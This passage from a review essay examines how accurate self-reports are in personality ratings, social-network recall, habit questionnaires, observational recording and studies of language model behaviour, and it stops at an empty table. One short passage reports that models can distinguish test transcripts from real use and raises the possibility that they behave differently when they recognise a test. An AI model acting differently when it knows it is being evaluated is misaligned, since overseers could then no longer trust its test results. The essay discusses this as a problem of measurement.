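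Romer and Revelle show how large this effect can be on the map that places dominance opposite submissiveness, which arranges eight traits in a circle. Neighbours such as dominance and extraversion should correlate at .71, and opposites at −1. But if an observer sees eight people, each showing one clear instance of a different trait, and gives each instance a single label, the correlation between any two traits is about −.14, whether they are neighbours or opposites, even though the observer has made no mistakes.

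They then ran a small experiment with eight psychology graduate students. The students read 32 statements about eight imaginary men, such as "Rick was self-confident at the meeting". Four chose the best of eight trait labels for each statement, and the other four rated each statement on all eight traits. Everyone then rated the men from memory. For each student, Romer and Revelle correlated the sets of relations between traits, as Shweder and D'Andrade had done, and averaged the results:

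| Comparison | Students who chose one label | Students who rated all eight traits |
|---|---|---|
| First coding and memory | .45 | .91 |
| First coding and meaning | .40 | .71 |
| Memory and meaning | .67 | .63 |

The pattern that Shweder and D'Andrade had attributed to memory appeared among the students who chose one label, but disappeared among those who rated all eight traits. Meaning influenced the latter group's first ratings as much as their later ones, so its influence need not have arisen during recall. Their correlation between memory and meaning was .63, close to the .65 obtained by multiplying .71 by .91.

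The experiment shows that choosing one label can produce the pattern, but it is weaker evidence about what happened in the earlier studies. The statements already contained trait words, so a student who rated "self-confident" for dominance was judging language, whereas an observer at a summer camp has to put a boy's behaviour into words.

One student's results also show how little the comparison reveals about memory for individuals. The student's first ratings of the eight men correlated only .11 with the ratings from memory, so the student had largely forgotten which man was which. Yet the relations between traits in the two sets of ratings correlated .92. A rater can know that domineering people are rarely submissive and still attach "domineering" to the wrong man. Romer and Revelle acknowledge that the accuracy of a rater's memory is a separate question.

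In a 1980 study, Shweder and D'Andrade had already allowed observers to use more than one label. Three observers coded a videotape of a family of four. The correlation between advising and suggesting was .00 in the coding and .51 in the ratings from memory. Romer and Revelle reply that the observers may still have used one label at a time, because "advised" describes a remark well enough without adding "suggested". This is possible, but they had no direct evidence, and correlations across four people are weak evidence for either side.

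A weaker version of the systematic distortion hypothesis survives these objections. When people rate someone from memory, they probably do overstate how closely similar-sounding acts are related, but some of the measured gap comes from how observers coded the acts. The ratings also contain information about individuals. At Newcomb's camp, they correlated .41 on average with the recorded frequencies, so the observers were not relying only on similarities in word meaning.

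Newcomb also distrusted the ratings because raters agreed almost as well about behaviours that only one or none of them had seen, such as making one's bed, as about behaviours that many had seen (reliabilities of .64 and .71). He reasoned that if guesses were this consistent, the other ratings might be nearly as invalid. Romer and Revelle think the raters may have made sensible inferences from what they had seen to what they hadn't. Newcomb gave no data on whether the guesses were right, so we can't tell which interpretation is correct. As with the imaginary waiters, agreement alone is weak evidence of accuracy.

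Most of this research is about people rating others, but D'Andrade and Shweder also found that similarity of meaning predicts which items correlate in personality questionnaires. A respondent who says that she criticises, ridicules and contradicts people may be describing three habits, or applying one belief about herself three times. Romer and Revelle interpret the consistency as a sign that people are using the words correctly. Consistent answers can still be wrong about how often each act occurs. Similarly, a language model might describe itself consistently in terms that fit any AI assistant.

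Questions about acts may suffer less from this problem than questions about traits. In *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings*, Semin and Greenslade distinguish verbs that describe what someone did in a situation from adjectives that describe what someone is like, and hypothesise that similarity of meaning does not affect ratings that use the verbs. If so, "How often do you interrupt?" would be a better question than "How rude are you?" However, the labels in the family videotape, including "advise" and "suggest", were also verbs.

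### Remembering whom one talked to

While this argument was going on, Bernard, Killworth and Sailer were comparing people's memories of their social contacts with records of those contacts. They called the people they questioned informants, as anthropologists do, even when asking them about their own behaviour. In seven experiments they studied teletype users, amateur radio operators, a university department, an office, a fraternity and people on an early electronic mail network. The mail system could automatically record who had written to whom, and how much.

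In the first experiment, deaf people in the Washington area typed messages to each other by teletype. They ranked the other members of their group by how much they communicated with each one. Twenty-five of them then kept logs for three weeks. The person a user communicated with most was among that user's top four choices only 52% of the time. Across all seven experiments, people could recall or predict less than half of their communications. In *Informant Accuracy in Social Network Data V*, Bernard, Killworth and Sailer concluded that what people say about their communications "bears no resemblance to their behavior".

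That goes too far, even on their own figures. With at least 24 other people to rank, a user who picked four at random would have included the right person at most one time in six. A hit rate of 52% is poor for mapping a network, but it is about three times as good as guessing. Polgar and Hammer got a much better result when they watched 20 regular customers of a Manhattan doughnut shop. The number of interactions the customers reported correlated at .69 with the number observed.

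The usual explanations for error explained little in the seven experiments. People who normally kept records of their contacts, such as the radio operators, were no more accurate than anyone else. People generally reported more recent periods more accurately, but recency explained only 6% of the variation in accuracy. They did worst on contacts from two weeks earlier, and better on both shorter and longer periods. People gave about the same answers when asked whom they liked as when asked whom they talked to, which suggests that many were answering from their general view of their relationships.

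In the 1984 review, Bernard and colleagues estimated, from reports on many other subjects, that about half of what people report is probably wrong in some way. The estimate combines very different kinds of error, from a missed hospital stay to a misremembered salary, and it is not the chance that any given answer is wrong. That chance can vary widely, as it did in one of the reviewed studies, in which P. G. Gray checked what 433 British government employees said about their sick leave over four and a half months. Of the 205 who had taken none, 192 said so, but only 74 of the 228 who had taken some gave the right answer. Those who had taken no leave could easily be right, whether they had searched their memory or merely assumed they had taken none.

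### The usual meeting and last week's meeting

Freeman, Romney and Freeman (1987) offered a more hopeful account of these errors. When people tried to recall who had attended a particular meeting, they tended to add regulars who had been absent and leave out occasional visitors who had come. Their answers could therefore describe the group's usual attendance well even when they were wrong about that meeting.

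Suppose a seminar has five regulars, who each attend eight meetings in ten, and five visitors, who each attend two in ten. If a member knows the regulars but remembers nothing about last week's meeting, they will name all five regulars when asked who came. That list correctly answers the question "Who usually comes?", but as a record of last week's meeting it will, on average, include one regular who was absent and omit one visitor who was present.

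It would not perfectly answer the question "How often does each person come?" If the member says that regulars always come and visitors never do, every figure is off by 20 percentage points. Like the runners who all added two, the member can put people in the right order and still get the amounts wrong.

Research on repeated events suggests that single occasions are especially hard to recall. Rubinova et al. re-analysed five studies and found that people often attached details to the wrong occasion. They were more accurate and consistent about the first and last occasions than about those in between. For example, someone may correctly remember that a waiter brought the wrong dish but place it at the wrong lunch. That mistake would make an answer about last Friday's lunch wrong without affecting an answer about lunches in general.

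If people remember their usual pattern of contact better than individual contacts, their reports should be more accurate when researchers compare them with the overall pattern. Romney and Faust made this comparison for one of Bernard, Killworth and Sailer's own groups in *Predicting the Structure of a Communications Network from Recalled Data*. They used different methods of analysis and found that what people recalled corresponded closely to what observers had seen. Bernard, Killworth and Sailer had themselves noticed that a group collectively knew who its most popular members were, even when individuals couldn't say whom they had talked to. However, pooling many people's answers cancels some individual errors, so a group can know its usual pattern better than any member does, which is little help to a researcher who has only one person's questionnaire.

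In *Predicting informant accuracy from patterns of recall among individuals*, Romney and Weller predicted which people were accurate from how closely their recall agreed with other people's. According to Bernard and colleagues, this method can separate relatively accurate people from inaccurate ones without a record of the behaviour, but it can't show how accurate any of them are.

Other evidence counts against a strong version of the idea. The teletype users were asked to rank the people they usually communicated with, and nearly half still left their most frequent contact out of the top four. Three weeks may have been an untypical sample of their contacts, but that can hardly explain all the misses. *Forgetting in the recall-based elicitation of personal and social networks* (Brewer, 2000), a review of research on how people list their contacts, found mixed evidence that people forget distant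 contacts more often than close ones. People also forget a significant proportion of their close contacts, whom they ought to remember if they could rely on knowledge of their usual pattern.

The pattern that people remember can itself be distorted. Freeman (1992), in *Filling in the Blanks*, found that people know who is affiliated with whom in their immediate social world, but that the overall pattern they perceive does not match how people interact. Real affiliations do not fall into separate categories. A member of the seminar may picture a group of regulars and a group of occasional visitors, when attendance varies gradually between the two. The member is then most likely to be wrong about the attendance of people in the middle.

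The usual pattern can also be out of date. A man who ran every Thursday for three years and stopped two months ago may still think of himself as a runner. If a survey asks how often he usually runs, he may say once a week, which was true until he stopped.

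## Habits performed without attention

People can use their beliefs to fill in what they have forgotten, but there are also things they never noticed. A smoker finishes a meal, takes out a cigarette and lights it while talking to a friend. If the end of the meal triggered the act without any decision, he may have nothing to remember ten minutes later, let alone when a researcher asks him about it next month. Yet on questionnaires about habit in the narrow sense, where a setting triggers an act automatically, he has to rate whether he starts smoking before he realises he is doing it. To answer, he needs to know something about moments when he wasn't paying attention.

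### How questionnaires measure habit

The most popular habit questionnaire in research on diet and exercise is the Self-Report Habit Index, which Verplanken and Orbell published in 2003. People rate how far they agree with 12 statements about a given behaviour, on a scale from 1 to 7. Some statements concern automaticity, the degree to which a situation sets off an act without deliberate thought ("Eating unhealthy snacks is something I do without thinking"). Others concern frequency ("I do frequently") or the person's identity ("that's typically 'me'"). The score is the average of the 12 ratings.

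Researchers often correlate habit scores with frequency to find out whether people with stronger habits perform an act more often. If the score itself includes ratings of frequency, the correlation will be too high. Gardner, Abraham and colleagues (2012), in *Towards parsimony in habit measurement*, therefore looked for the items that best measured automaticity alone. They asked seven psychologists whether each item matched a definition of automaticity, frequency or identity, and how certain they were. The psychologists were almost completely certain that four items measured automaticity.

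The Self-Report Behavioural Automaticity Index has four items. One is "I do without thinking", and the others are about doing something "automatically", doing it "without having to consciously remember", and starting it before noticing. Psychologists judged what the items are about, but respondents could still be unable to answer them correctly.

Researchers also commonly measure habit without asking about automaticity. Respondents rate how often they do something, from 1 (rarely or never) to 4 (most or all days). They use another scale from 1 to 4 to rate how often they do it in the same place, at the same time of day, with the same people or in the same mood. The researcher multiplies the frequency rating by one of these context ratings to get a score from 1 to 16. Researchers reason that people form habits by repeating an act in a stable setting, so someone who has often done this has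 probably formed one.

But a surgeon who operates every day in the same theatre and deliberates over every case would score 4 × 4 = 16, while a driver who fastens the seat belt of a rented car twice a year without thinking would score 1 × 4 = 4. Only the driver acts automatically, so both scores would be misleading even if both people had answered accurately.

### What people think about while answering

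Gardner and Tang (2013), in *Reflecting on non-reflective action*, asked 20 students at a British university to think aloud as they filled in the 12-item index and the measure based on frequency and setting. The questions covered eating unhealthy snacks, commuting by public transport, drinking alcohol, and having a second drink in a pub or bar. The researchers found problems in 150 of the 1,440 responses (about 10%), and 18 of the 20 students had at least one problem.

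| Problem | Responses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Took the question to mean something else | 64 | Took "hard not to do" to be about the lack of other ways to commute |
| Could not work out what the question meant | 29 | Wasn't sure whether "my usual routine" meant in general or only when in a bar |
| Needed a setting that the question left out | 27 | Drank automatically in a pub but not at home |
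| Understood the question but doubted the answer | 13 | Didn't know what mood they were in when travelling to university |
| Had trouble remembering the behaviour or its setting | 13 | Guessed how many days they had eaten snacks |
| Worried about how the answer would look | 4 | Feared that agreeing would make them sound like an alcoholic |

Some of these misunderstandings could change a score greatly. "I do without having to consciously remember" is meant to measure whether someone starts an act without awareness, but some students thought it asked whether they would remember the act later. A student who drinks automatically but remembers every drink might therefore disagree with it. When asked whether they commuted in the same physical location, some students said practically always, because they started from home or caught the bus at the same stop. Another said never, because a commuter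 is always moving. For someone who commutes every day, the first reading gives a score of 16 and the second gives 4.

Only three students said they weren't confident about judging whether they did something automatically, and the item "I do without thinking" caused one problem in 80 responses. These low counts are limited evidence that the students judged correctly, because the method only detects difficulties that people mention. A student who is confident but wrong that she snacks without thinking would report no difficulty, and Gardner and Tang had no independent measure of automaticity to check her answer against. They also point out that most of the students had weak or moderate habits, so the study may have missed problems that people with strong habits would have.

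### Why people think they do it

People seem to be more clearly mistaken when they explain their habits. Mazar and Wood (2022), in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, studied coffee drinking among 112 American college students. According to Miller (2022), in *Wake up and smell the habit*, the students said tiredness was about twice as important as habit in making them drink coffee. They then recorded every two hours for a week whether they had drunk coffee and how tired they were. Habit influenced their coffee drinking as strongly as tiredness did. The students cited tiredness more often than habit even when the researchers offered them money for accurate explanations.

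So tiredness did matter, but less, relative to habit, than the students thought. Some of them may also have taken "What drives your coffee drinking?" to mean "What does coffee do for you?", and "It wakes me up" is a good answer to that question.

In their other study, an online experiment with 809 adults, Mazar and Wood created the habit themselves. Participants first recalled a happy, sad or neutral event, which was meant to affect their mood. They then practised pressing one key for "yes" and another for "no". When the researchers asked whether they would do some extra trials to help, participants answered with the same keys. Those who had practised the "no" key much more than the "yes" key were more likely to refuse than those who had practised both equally. But participants mostly attributed their answer to their mood.

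This is better evidence of what caused the behaviour than the coffee study, because the researchers controlled how much each person practised. However, pressing a key for a few minutes is very different from drinking coffee every morning for years.

The results fit a 1977 argument by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson that people often can't observe what causes their behaviour, and explain it with a theory about what would plausibly cause it. *The subjective experience of habit captured by self-report indexes* (Hagger, Rebar and colleagues, 2014), a commentary on habit measures, summarises the evidence Nisbett and Wilson reviewed. People may fail to identify what they responded to, notice that they responded, or connect the two.

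Tiredness is a plausible reason for drinking coffee, but practice at pressing a "no" key is such a strange reason for refusing to help someone that it is unlikely to occur to the person who refused. Mazar and Wood's participants also emphasised inner states when they explained other people's behaviour, although they couldn't feel those people's moods or tiredness. This suggests that they relied at least partly on a general theory of why people do things. In a 2022 CNN article, Wood and Mazar add that people find habit an unsatisfying explanation and look for a better one.

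How wrong these explanations are depends partly on how habits work. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021), in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, treat habits and goals as separate systems that interact. A commentary on their paper, *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits*, argues that they dismissed goal-based explanations too easily. If the critics are right, a student who drinks coffee every morning at eight may still be doing it to wake up, even on days when she isn't especially tired. If she said on such a day that she drank it because she was tired, she would be wrong about the tiredness but right about the coffee's purpose.

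The coffee study also partly supports self-report. Mazar and Wood measured habit strength largely by asking the students how regularly they drank coffee in the same setting and how automatic it felt, and the answers helped predict when the students drank coffee. The students therefore gave useful information about their habits even though they underestimated how much those habits mattered. This is a reason to trust people's answers about what they do more than their answers about why they do it.

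### Whether strong habits are harder to recall

If people pay little attention to habitual acts, they should find their strongest habits the hardest to report. *Habits bias physical activity self-reports* describes a test of this with 31 undergraduates, who wore pedometers for four weeks. They reported their exercise on a weekly questionnaire and completed another about how habitual it was. When a student reported more exercise than usual, the pedometer generally showed more steps, about 74 for each extra point on the exercise questionnaire. This relationship was weaker for students with stronger habits, falling by about 13 steps for each extra point of habit strength.

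The study's explanation, offered only as speculation, is that these students were less aware of what they were doing. But they may have exercised about the same amount every week. Suppose one man runs three times every week but sometimes reports two runs and sometimes four. His reports can't track his running, because it never changes. If another man runs anywhere from zero to six times a week and makes errors of the same size, his reports will track his running quite well. The first man looks worse at reporting only because his behaviour varies less.

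Regular acts merge in memory, as Hagger and colleagues note, so even students who paid full attention every time they exercised may have found the occasions hard to tell apart a week later.

The study concludes that people with strong exercise habits underestimate their activity. But a weaker link between reported and measured activity suggests only that their reports are less accurate, not that they err in a particular direction. The study had 31 students, so even the difference in accuracy needs to be confirmed in a larger group.

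### What people can notice afterwards

People may be able to report that an act was automatic even if they didn't notice it begin. Gardner and Tang describe a defence of habit questionnaires based on the idea that respondents realise afterwards that they weren't aware of starting. A smoker, for example, may not remember lighting his cigarette, but he sees that it is lit and concludes that he must have lit it automatically.

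Hagger and colleagues reply that failing to remember an act doesn't make it a habit. The smoker may have decided to light the cigarette and then forgotten the decision. Even if he did act automatically, habit may not have been the cause, because people also react automatically to things they have never come across before. Smoking also involves more than lighting up, since a smoker who wants a cigarette after a meal but has run out needs to plan where to buy some.

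A smoker who is asked soon enough can probably say whether lighting a cigarette felt automatic, and perhaps whether he was thinking about something else. He is much less able to say that the end of a meal triggered it, because he would need to compare meals with other occasions, including times when he didn't smoke. He also can't say how often he lights up without noticing, because he only knows about the times he caught himself. Habits such as interrupting a colleague are harder to notice than smoking because they leave no physical sign like a lit cigarette.

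Even this limited knowledge could help researchers tell people with strong habits from people with weak ones. *On the Role of Habit in Self-Reported and Observed Hand Hygiene Behavior* (2019) reports a study in which healthcare workers wore body cameras and rated their hand washing on the four automaticity items. Workers who rated it as more automatic washed their hands more consistently on video. The association held after controlling for the workers' knowledge and intentions, which were weaker predictors. In this study and another on food preparation, correlations between habit and hand hygiene ranged from .27 to .57.

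The cameras could show whether people washed their hands, but not whether they did so automatically. Workers who knew they washed their hands often might have assumed they did it without thinking. In theory, intentions should affect handwashing less when the habit is strong, because the setting triggers the act whatever the person intends. The study found no significant effect of this kind, so it can't rule out the simpler explanation that the workers were partly reporting how often they washed.

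People can also feel that an act is automatic without knowing how often they fail to do it. In *Comparing observed with self-reported hand hygiene adherence* (2026), hospital nurses said they cleaned their hands in 95.1% of the situations where they should, and physicians said 91.0%. These figures did not match their observed behaviour. The researchers list overestimation, time pressure and the wish to look good as possible reasons. Staff may also find it harder to notice when they forget to wash than when they wash, because only washing leaves their hands wet.

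Jenner, Fletcher and colleagues watched 71 healthcare staff for 132 hours (*Discrepancy between self-reported and observed hand hygiene behaviour in healthcare professionals*, 2006). The staff had 1,284 opportunities to clean their hands and followed the guidelines very poorly.

With enough records, researchers can look for signs of automaticity without asking anyone. Steiny Wellsjo (2021) analysed 123 million occasions on which 13,606 hospital workers were expected to wash their hands. The workers' habits stayed stable as fatigue varied, whereas one would expect them to skip washing more often when tired if they had to think about it each time. The habits also depended on particular cues and could break down when the setting changed. Steiny Wellsjo concluded that a model in which cues trigger washing automatically described the workers' behaviour well.

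## What direct observation captures and what it misses

To record behaviour, a researcher chooses situations, samples the behaviour in them, labels what happened, and adds up the labels. A hospital that wants to record how often its staff wash their hands, for example, has to decide which wards to watch, when to watch them, what counts as washing, and how to turn the results into a rate. An error at any step makes the record inaccurate, and a researcher who checks self-reports against that record may then blame the error on the people who gave the reports.

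### Recording what people do

Gosling and colleagues videotaped the business students for the whole of one meeting, but one meeting covers very little of a student's life. Vazire and Mehl used the Electronically Activated Recorder, which samples more of it by recording short snippets of sound through the day. *Cross-species conversations*, a paper on how people talk to their pets, gives five random snippets an hour as an example. According to *Conversational Time Travel*, 30-second snippets may cover only about 2.5% of the day, which is what one snippet every 20 minutes would give. That can be enough to estimate how much someone talks, but a brief event that happens once a week will probably be missed.

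Someone then has to listen to the recordings. For *Associations between psychometrically assessed life history strategy and daily behavior*, research assistants coded every clip for 31 variables. 11 assistants independently coded the same 110 clips to check whether they used the labels in the same way. The researchers dropped any behaviour whose Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, fell below .41.

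Kappa measures how much coders agree beyond chance. Suppose two coders each hear an argument in 10% of clips. If they labelled clips at random at that rate, both would mark an argument in 1% of clips and neither would in 81%, so they would agree on 82%. If they agree on 90%, kappa is their gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain, or (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. This is just above the cut-off, although each coder confirms only half of the arguments the other hears.

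In that study, a single assistant coded all of a participant's clips. If one assistant counts too many remarks as complaints, the participants she codes will seem to complain more than other participants do. Good agreement on the test clips makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

A motion sensor can record movement without anyone having to watch or listen. The one Stone and colleagues attached to people's thighs records continuously and sorts movement into sitting or lying, standing, and stepping.

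Researchers who use phone logs also don't have to watch anyone, but they still have to decide how to turn the logs into a count of behaviour. In *Self‐Reported Versus Objectively Logged Social Media Use*, Griffiths, Halliwell and colleagues (2026) had 103 people request their data files from TikTok, which listed each video the app had delivered to them and when. The researchers counted the videos from one month and grouped them into sessions, ending a session at any gap of five minutes or more. Using a gap of 10 or 15 minutes gave similar results. They called sessions longer than an hour "binge scrolling", and chose that limit themselves because the field has no standard definition of a binge.

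### Recording what a model does

A researcher can put a language model in the same situation a thousand times, which nobody can do with a person. The simplest method is to send a prompt, collect the reply and label it. For *Your LLM, Your Style*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,200 scenarios covering 20 patterns of behaviour, each with two sensible ways to act. In the scenarios about organisation, for example, the model can start with a loose arrangement and adapt it, or set up fixed categories first. A program identifies which option each reply takes, and the researchers calculate how often the model takes each one.

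In the four kinds of scenario, the model says what it would do itself, advises a user about everyday life, recommends a strategy for a task, or carries out the task. A model's statement of what it would do is closer to a self-report than to a record of behaviour, although it concerns a specific situation. Watching the model carry out a task is a better example of direct observation.

Researchers can also record an agent (a language model that can use tools and work in several steps) as it works through a whole task. The record contains its messages, web searches and any code it executed. A program can count the searches, but someone has to read the record to determine whether the agent admitted a mistake. Because people read slowly, researchers often give this work to an LLM judge, a language model that labels or rates another model's outputs.

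### How many samples a record needs

If a recorder takes 300 independent snippets of a man's week and he is laughing in 12 of them, his recorded rate is 4%, but another 300 snippets might have shown him laughing in 9 or 16. The typical size of this sampling error is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of samples. With a rate of 4% and 300 samples, it is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 300) ≈ 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points.

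Whether a sampling error of 1.1 points is large depends on how much people differ. Reliability is the share of the variance in a measure that is not measurement noise. If people's recorded rates have a standard deviation of 3.6 points, their variance is 3.6² = 12.96. The squared sampling error is 1.28, so reliability is (12.96 − 1.28) / 12.96 = 0.90.

The same number of samples gives a much worse record of a rare act:

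| | Common act | Rare act |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 4% | 0.1% |
| Standard deviation of recorded rates | 3.6 points | 0.3 points |
| Sampling error with 300 samples | 1.13 points | 0.18 points |
| Share of variance due to noise | 10% | 37% |
| Reliability | 0.90 | 0.63 |

The sampling error for the rare act is smaller in absolute terms but much larger relative to the differences between people. Someone who performs the act at the average rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance of not doing it in any of the 300 samples, and would then be indistinguishable from someone who never does it. Raising the reliability to 0.90 would take about 1,600 samples.

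These figures assume that the snippets are independent. Snippets recorded a few minutes apart often come from the same conversation, so they tend to get the same label. If every conversation supplied three snippets with identical labels, 300 snippets would contain only as much information as 100 independent ones. The sampling error for the common act would rise to 2.0 points, and its reliability would fall to about 0.70.

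A similar mistake with language models is to collect many replies to only one prompt. A thousand replies give a precise rate for that prompt, but they may show little about other prompts of the same type. A researcher who wants to know how often a model goes along with false claims needs to test it on many different false claims.

Noise in the record also makes self-reports look less accurate than they are. If the errors in the reports are unrelated to the errors in the record, then:

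observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of reports × reliability of record)

Suppose the true correlation is .60 and the reports have a reliability of 0.80. The expected observed correlation is then .60 × √(0.80 × 0.90) = .51 for the common act and .60 × √(0.80 × 0.63) = .43 for the rare act. People would appear to know less about the rare act, although in this example they know both equally well. Even someone who knew the true rates exactly could only reach a correlation of √0.63 = .79 for the rare act, a limit known as the noise ceiling.

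Gosling and colleagues found a correlation of .07 between self-reported and observed interrupting. Noise is unlikely to explain a correlation that low. Even if both measures had a reliability of only .50, the true correlation would be .14.

### What a reliable record can get wrong

Reliability measures how closely repeated observations would agree, so it doesn't reveal errors that recur every time. Observing people in unrepresentative situations can cause such errors. Vazire and Mehl point out that people in a laboratory may try to make a good impression or do what they think the experimenter wants, and that the setting limits what they can do. A researcher could instead use real-life outcomes, such as getting hired or divorced, but these depend heavily on things outside the person's control.

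Liu and colleagues found that the situation can have a large effect on a model's behaviour. When they split the scenarios of one kind into two halves, a model's profile across the 20 patterns of behaviour correlated .93 on average between the halves. When they compared a model's profiles across the four kinds of scenario, the average correlation was only .76, with a range of .37 to .97. The two kinds of advice gave similar profiles (.89), while scenarios about what the model itself would do and scenarios about tasks gave less similar ones (.63). For a typical pattern of behaviour, a model's rate differed by 23 percentage points between the kinds of scenario where it was highest and lowest. A researcher who used only one kind of scenario could therefore have a very reliable record and still be badly wrong about the other kinds.

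Observers, like informants, have to guess at motives, so they have trouble with descriptions such as "I appeared cooperative in order to get my way". If an observer and the person observed disagree about such a motive, the observer isn't obviously right. Gosling and colleagues expected people to agree more about acts that are easy to observe and acts that are common, partly because observers tend to miss rare ones. Both qualities did help predict agreement.

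Devices avoid such guesses but may measure something other than the behaviour of interest. Griffiths and colleagues note that a phone's screen-time log records how long someone used an app but gives little indication of whether they were posting or only scrolling. A wristband can't record anything about its wearer while it is off the wrist. *A systematic review on passive sensing for the prediction of suicidal thoughts* describes a study of young adult patients who wore Fitbits, in which the most common obstacles to wearing them were activities in water (45.7%) and forgetting to put the device on (39.4%). A swimmer who takes off her wristband at the pool may look inactive in the data.

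An empty or sparse log can also be misleading. *Acceptability of Personal Sensing Among People With Alcohol Use Disorder* could not calculate how well participants had complied with the collection of their calls, messages and locations. A participant with few logged messages might have sent few, or might have deleted others before the researchers collected the data. Gaps in location data might mean that a participant had switched off location services.

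### People who refuse, and people who know they are being watched

Many people refuse to share their logs. Griffiths and colleagues cite compliance rates of 13% to 35% in studies that asked participants to find and upload phone records. Their own participants had to request a file from TikTok, wait 2 to 14 days for it, and send it to the researchers. *Attitudes towards Participation in a Passive Data Collection Experiment* reviewed studies in which phones would collect data automatically, and found that usually fewer than half of people were willing to take part.

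Willingness to share also depends on the kind of data. Among 201 psychiatric outpatients with a working phone, 61% would let researchers see how long they slept, but 41% would share the length of the texts they received, according to *Psychiatry Outpatients’ Willingness to Share Social Media Posts and Smartphone Data*.

Refusals matter more because they are not random. *Willingness of Participation in an Application-Based Digital Data Collection* found that younger people and those who used more of their phone's features were more willing to share data. A study based on such volunteers may overestimate how much the general population uses its phones. It may also misestimate the accuracy of self-reports. If only heavy users take part, their phone use will vary less than the general population's, which will tend to lower the correlation between their reports and the record.

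Those who do take part may change their behaviour because they know someone is recording them, an effect called reactivity. A nurse, for example, may wash her hands more often when an observer is beside her. The audio recorder reduces this problem because its wearers don't know when it is running. *Cross-species conversations* cites evidence that they stop being self-conscious about it within two hours.

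Researchers can't always make a recorder easy to forget, because the law may require them to protect other people who could be recorded. *New Evaluation of the Electronically Activated Recorder (EAR)* examined what happens when participants wear a button warning others that they may be recorded. Such a button could change what those people say, even if the wearer has stopped thinking about the device.

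The assistants who coded 31 variables also noted when participants talked about being in the study, as a sign that they were thinking about the recorder. The researchers considered such talk acceptably rare. This measure misses people who think about the recorder without mentioning it, or who avoid an argument because of it.

Language models may react to tests in a similar way. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, scoring from 0.76 to 0.89 where guessing would score 0.5. Li and colleagues did not measure whether models behave differently when they recognise a test, but that possibility leads *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) to call test recognition "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument".

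### AgentHabit, a record of how models work

In *AGENTHABIT*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded how language models carry out everyday tasks that allow several reasonable approaches. For example, when a parent asks how to limit a child's tablet use automatically, Claude asks which device the child has, while GPT gives instructions for several devices without asking. Some parents would welcome the question and others would be annoyed by it, but a test that only checks whether the final answer is correct would miss this difference between the models.

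To decide which habits to record, the researchers first had eight models do 17 tasks three times each, which produced 408 runs. Three of the researchers spent more than 20 hours each reading these runs, and three language models read them too. Together they proposed 716 ways the runs differed, 583 of them from the language models. The researchers then merged duplicates and removed differences that did not recur across tasks, which left 23 behavioural axes.

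Each axis is a question about the agent's behaviour with a fixed set of possible labels. One axis records whether an agent revising its work after criticism admits a mistake, explains the change without accepting fault, mentions the change without giving a reason, or revises without comment. A rule for each axis specifies which part of the run to examine. The labels mostly describe visible behaviour, so whoever applies them doesn't have to guess what the agent intended. Some still require difficult judgements, such as whether all of a user's requirements could have been met at once.

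To choose situations, Song and colleagues began with 2,821 categories of request from Anthropic's published data on the use of its Claude models. They kept those that an agent could handle in several ways, left out software engineering, and grouped the remaining 1,058 into 86 areas. They wrote a new task for each area and had 18 models do every task three times, for a total of 4,644 runs.

The agents could search the web, run code and ask the user questions. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played the user. It wrote in a style based on real conversations and had private information that it shared only under certain conditions. Three human raters gave its messages an average score of 4.55 out of 5 for naturalness. Even so, a simulated user may be more patient than a real one, or less interested in the answer.

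Each area has one task, so a rare kind of request counts as much as a common one. The rates across this set of tasks may therefore differ from those users see in their own conversations.

### Who labelled the runs, and how well

An LLM judge, Qwen3.8-27B, labelled every run on every axis three times without knowing which model had produced it. To choose the judge, Song and colleagues had three people label 17 runs on all 23 axes, giving 391 cases. All three people chose the same label in 47% of cases, exactly two agreed in 46%, and all three disagreed in the other 7%. The judge matched the majority label in 83.5% of the 364 cases that had one. On average, any pair of people agreed in only 63% of cases.

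This comparison favours the judge, because a majority label is less noisy than one person's label and the 83.5% excludes the 27 cases on which all the people disagreed. Across all 391 cases, the judge agreed with the individual people 65%, 70% and 82% of the time. The average of 72% is still higher than the agreement between the people, so the judge was probably at least as good as one more human labeller.

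More seriously, careful people disagreed on more than a third of the labels. Some of these disagreements are random and will largely cancel out over hundreds of labels. But if the judge consistently applies a rule more strictly than people do, it will make the same error in all 4,644 runs.

### Whether the habits carried over to other tasks

Song and colleagues built a profile of each model showing how often it received each label on each axis. When information was missing, most GPT and Claude models usually stated their assumptions, while Qwen and Google's models more often left them unstated. GPT models often completed tasks without running any code, whereas Claude models often ran code both before and after their first substantial answer.

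To check that these profiles did not depend on particular tasks, the researchers split the tasks into two sets at random and made a profile of each model from each set. They then looked for the profile from the second set that was most similar to a given profile from the first. They repeated this 1,000 times for each size of set:

| Tasks in the first set | Closest profile came from the same model | Closest profile came from the same family |
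|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.2% | 63.8% |
| 9 | 80.2% | 98.9% |
| 43 (half) | 89.9% | 100% |

When each set contained half the tasks, every mismatch was between models of the same family, such as two versions of GPT-5.6. A single task was often not enough to identify even the family, so one conversation is weak evidence of a model's habits.

This shows that the profiles are stable across tasks, but the tools, the general instructions and the simulated user stayed the same throughout. Different instructions can change some habits greatly. When Song and colleagues told the model Gemma 4 31B to use decorative symbols extensively, its rate of doing so rose from 16.5% to 98.4%. Telling it to cite sources throughout its answers raised its citation rate only from 4.1% to 6.6%. A record made under one set of instructions may therefore be a poor guide to how often a model uses decorative symbols in an app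 with different instructions, but a better guide to how often it cites sources there.

### Asking the models about their own habits

Making this record was expensive, so Song and colleagues tested whether they could get the same information by asking the models. They gave 14 of the models a multiple-choice question for each of the 23 axes and told them to report what they usually do rather than what an ideal assistant should do. Each model answered every question ten times, with the options in varying order.

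On average, the option a model chose most often matched its most common recorded behaviour on 50.9% of the axes, compared with 33.3% expected from random answers. GPT-5.6 Terra had the highest match rate, at 69.6%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest, at 34.8%.

For each axis, the researchers also compared the most popular answer across all the models with how often the models behaved that way:

| Behaviour | Share of answers | Recorded frequency |
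|---|---|---|
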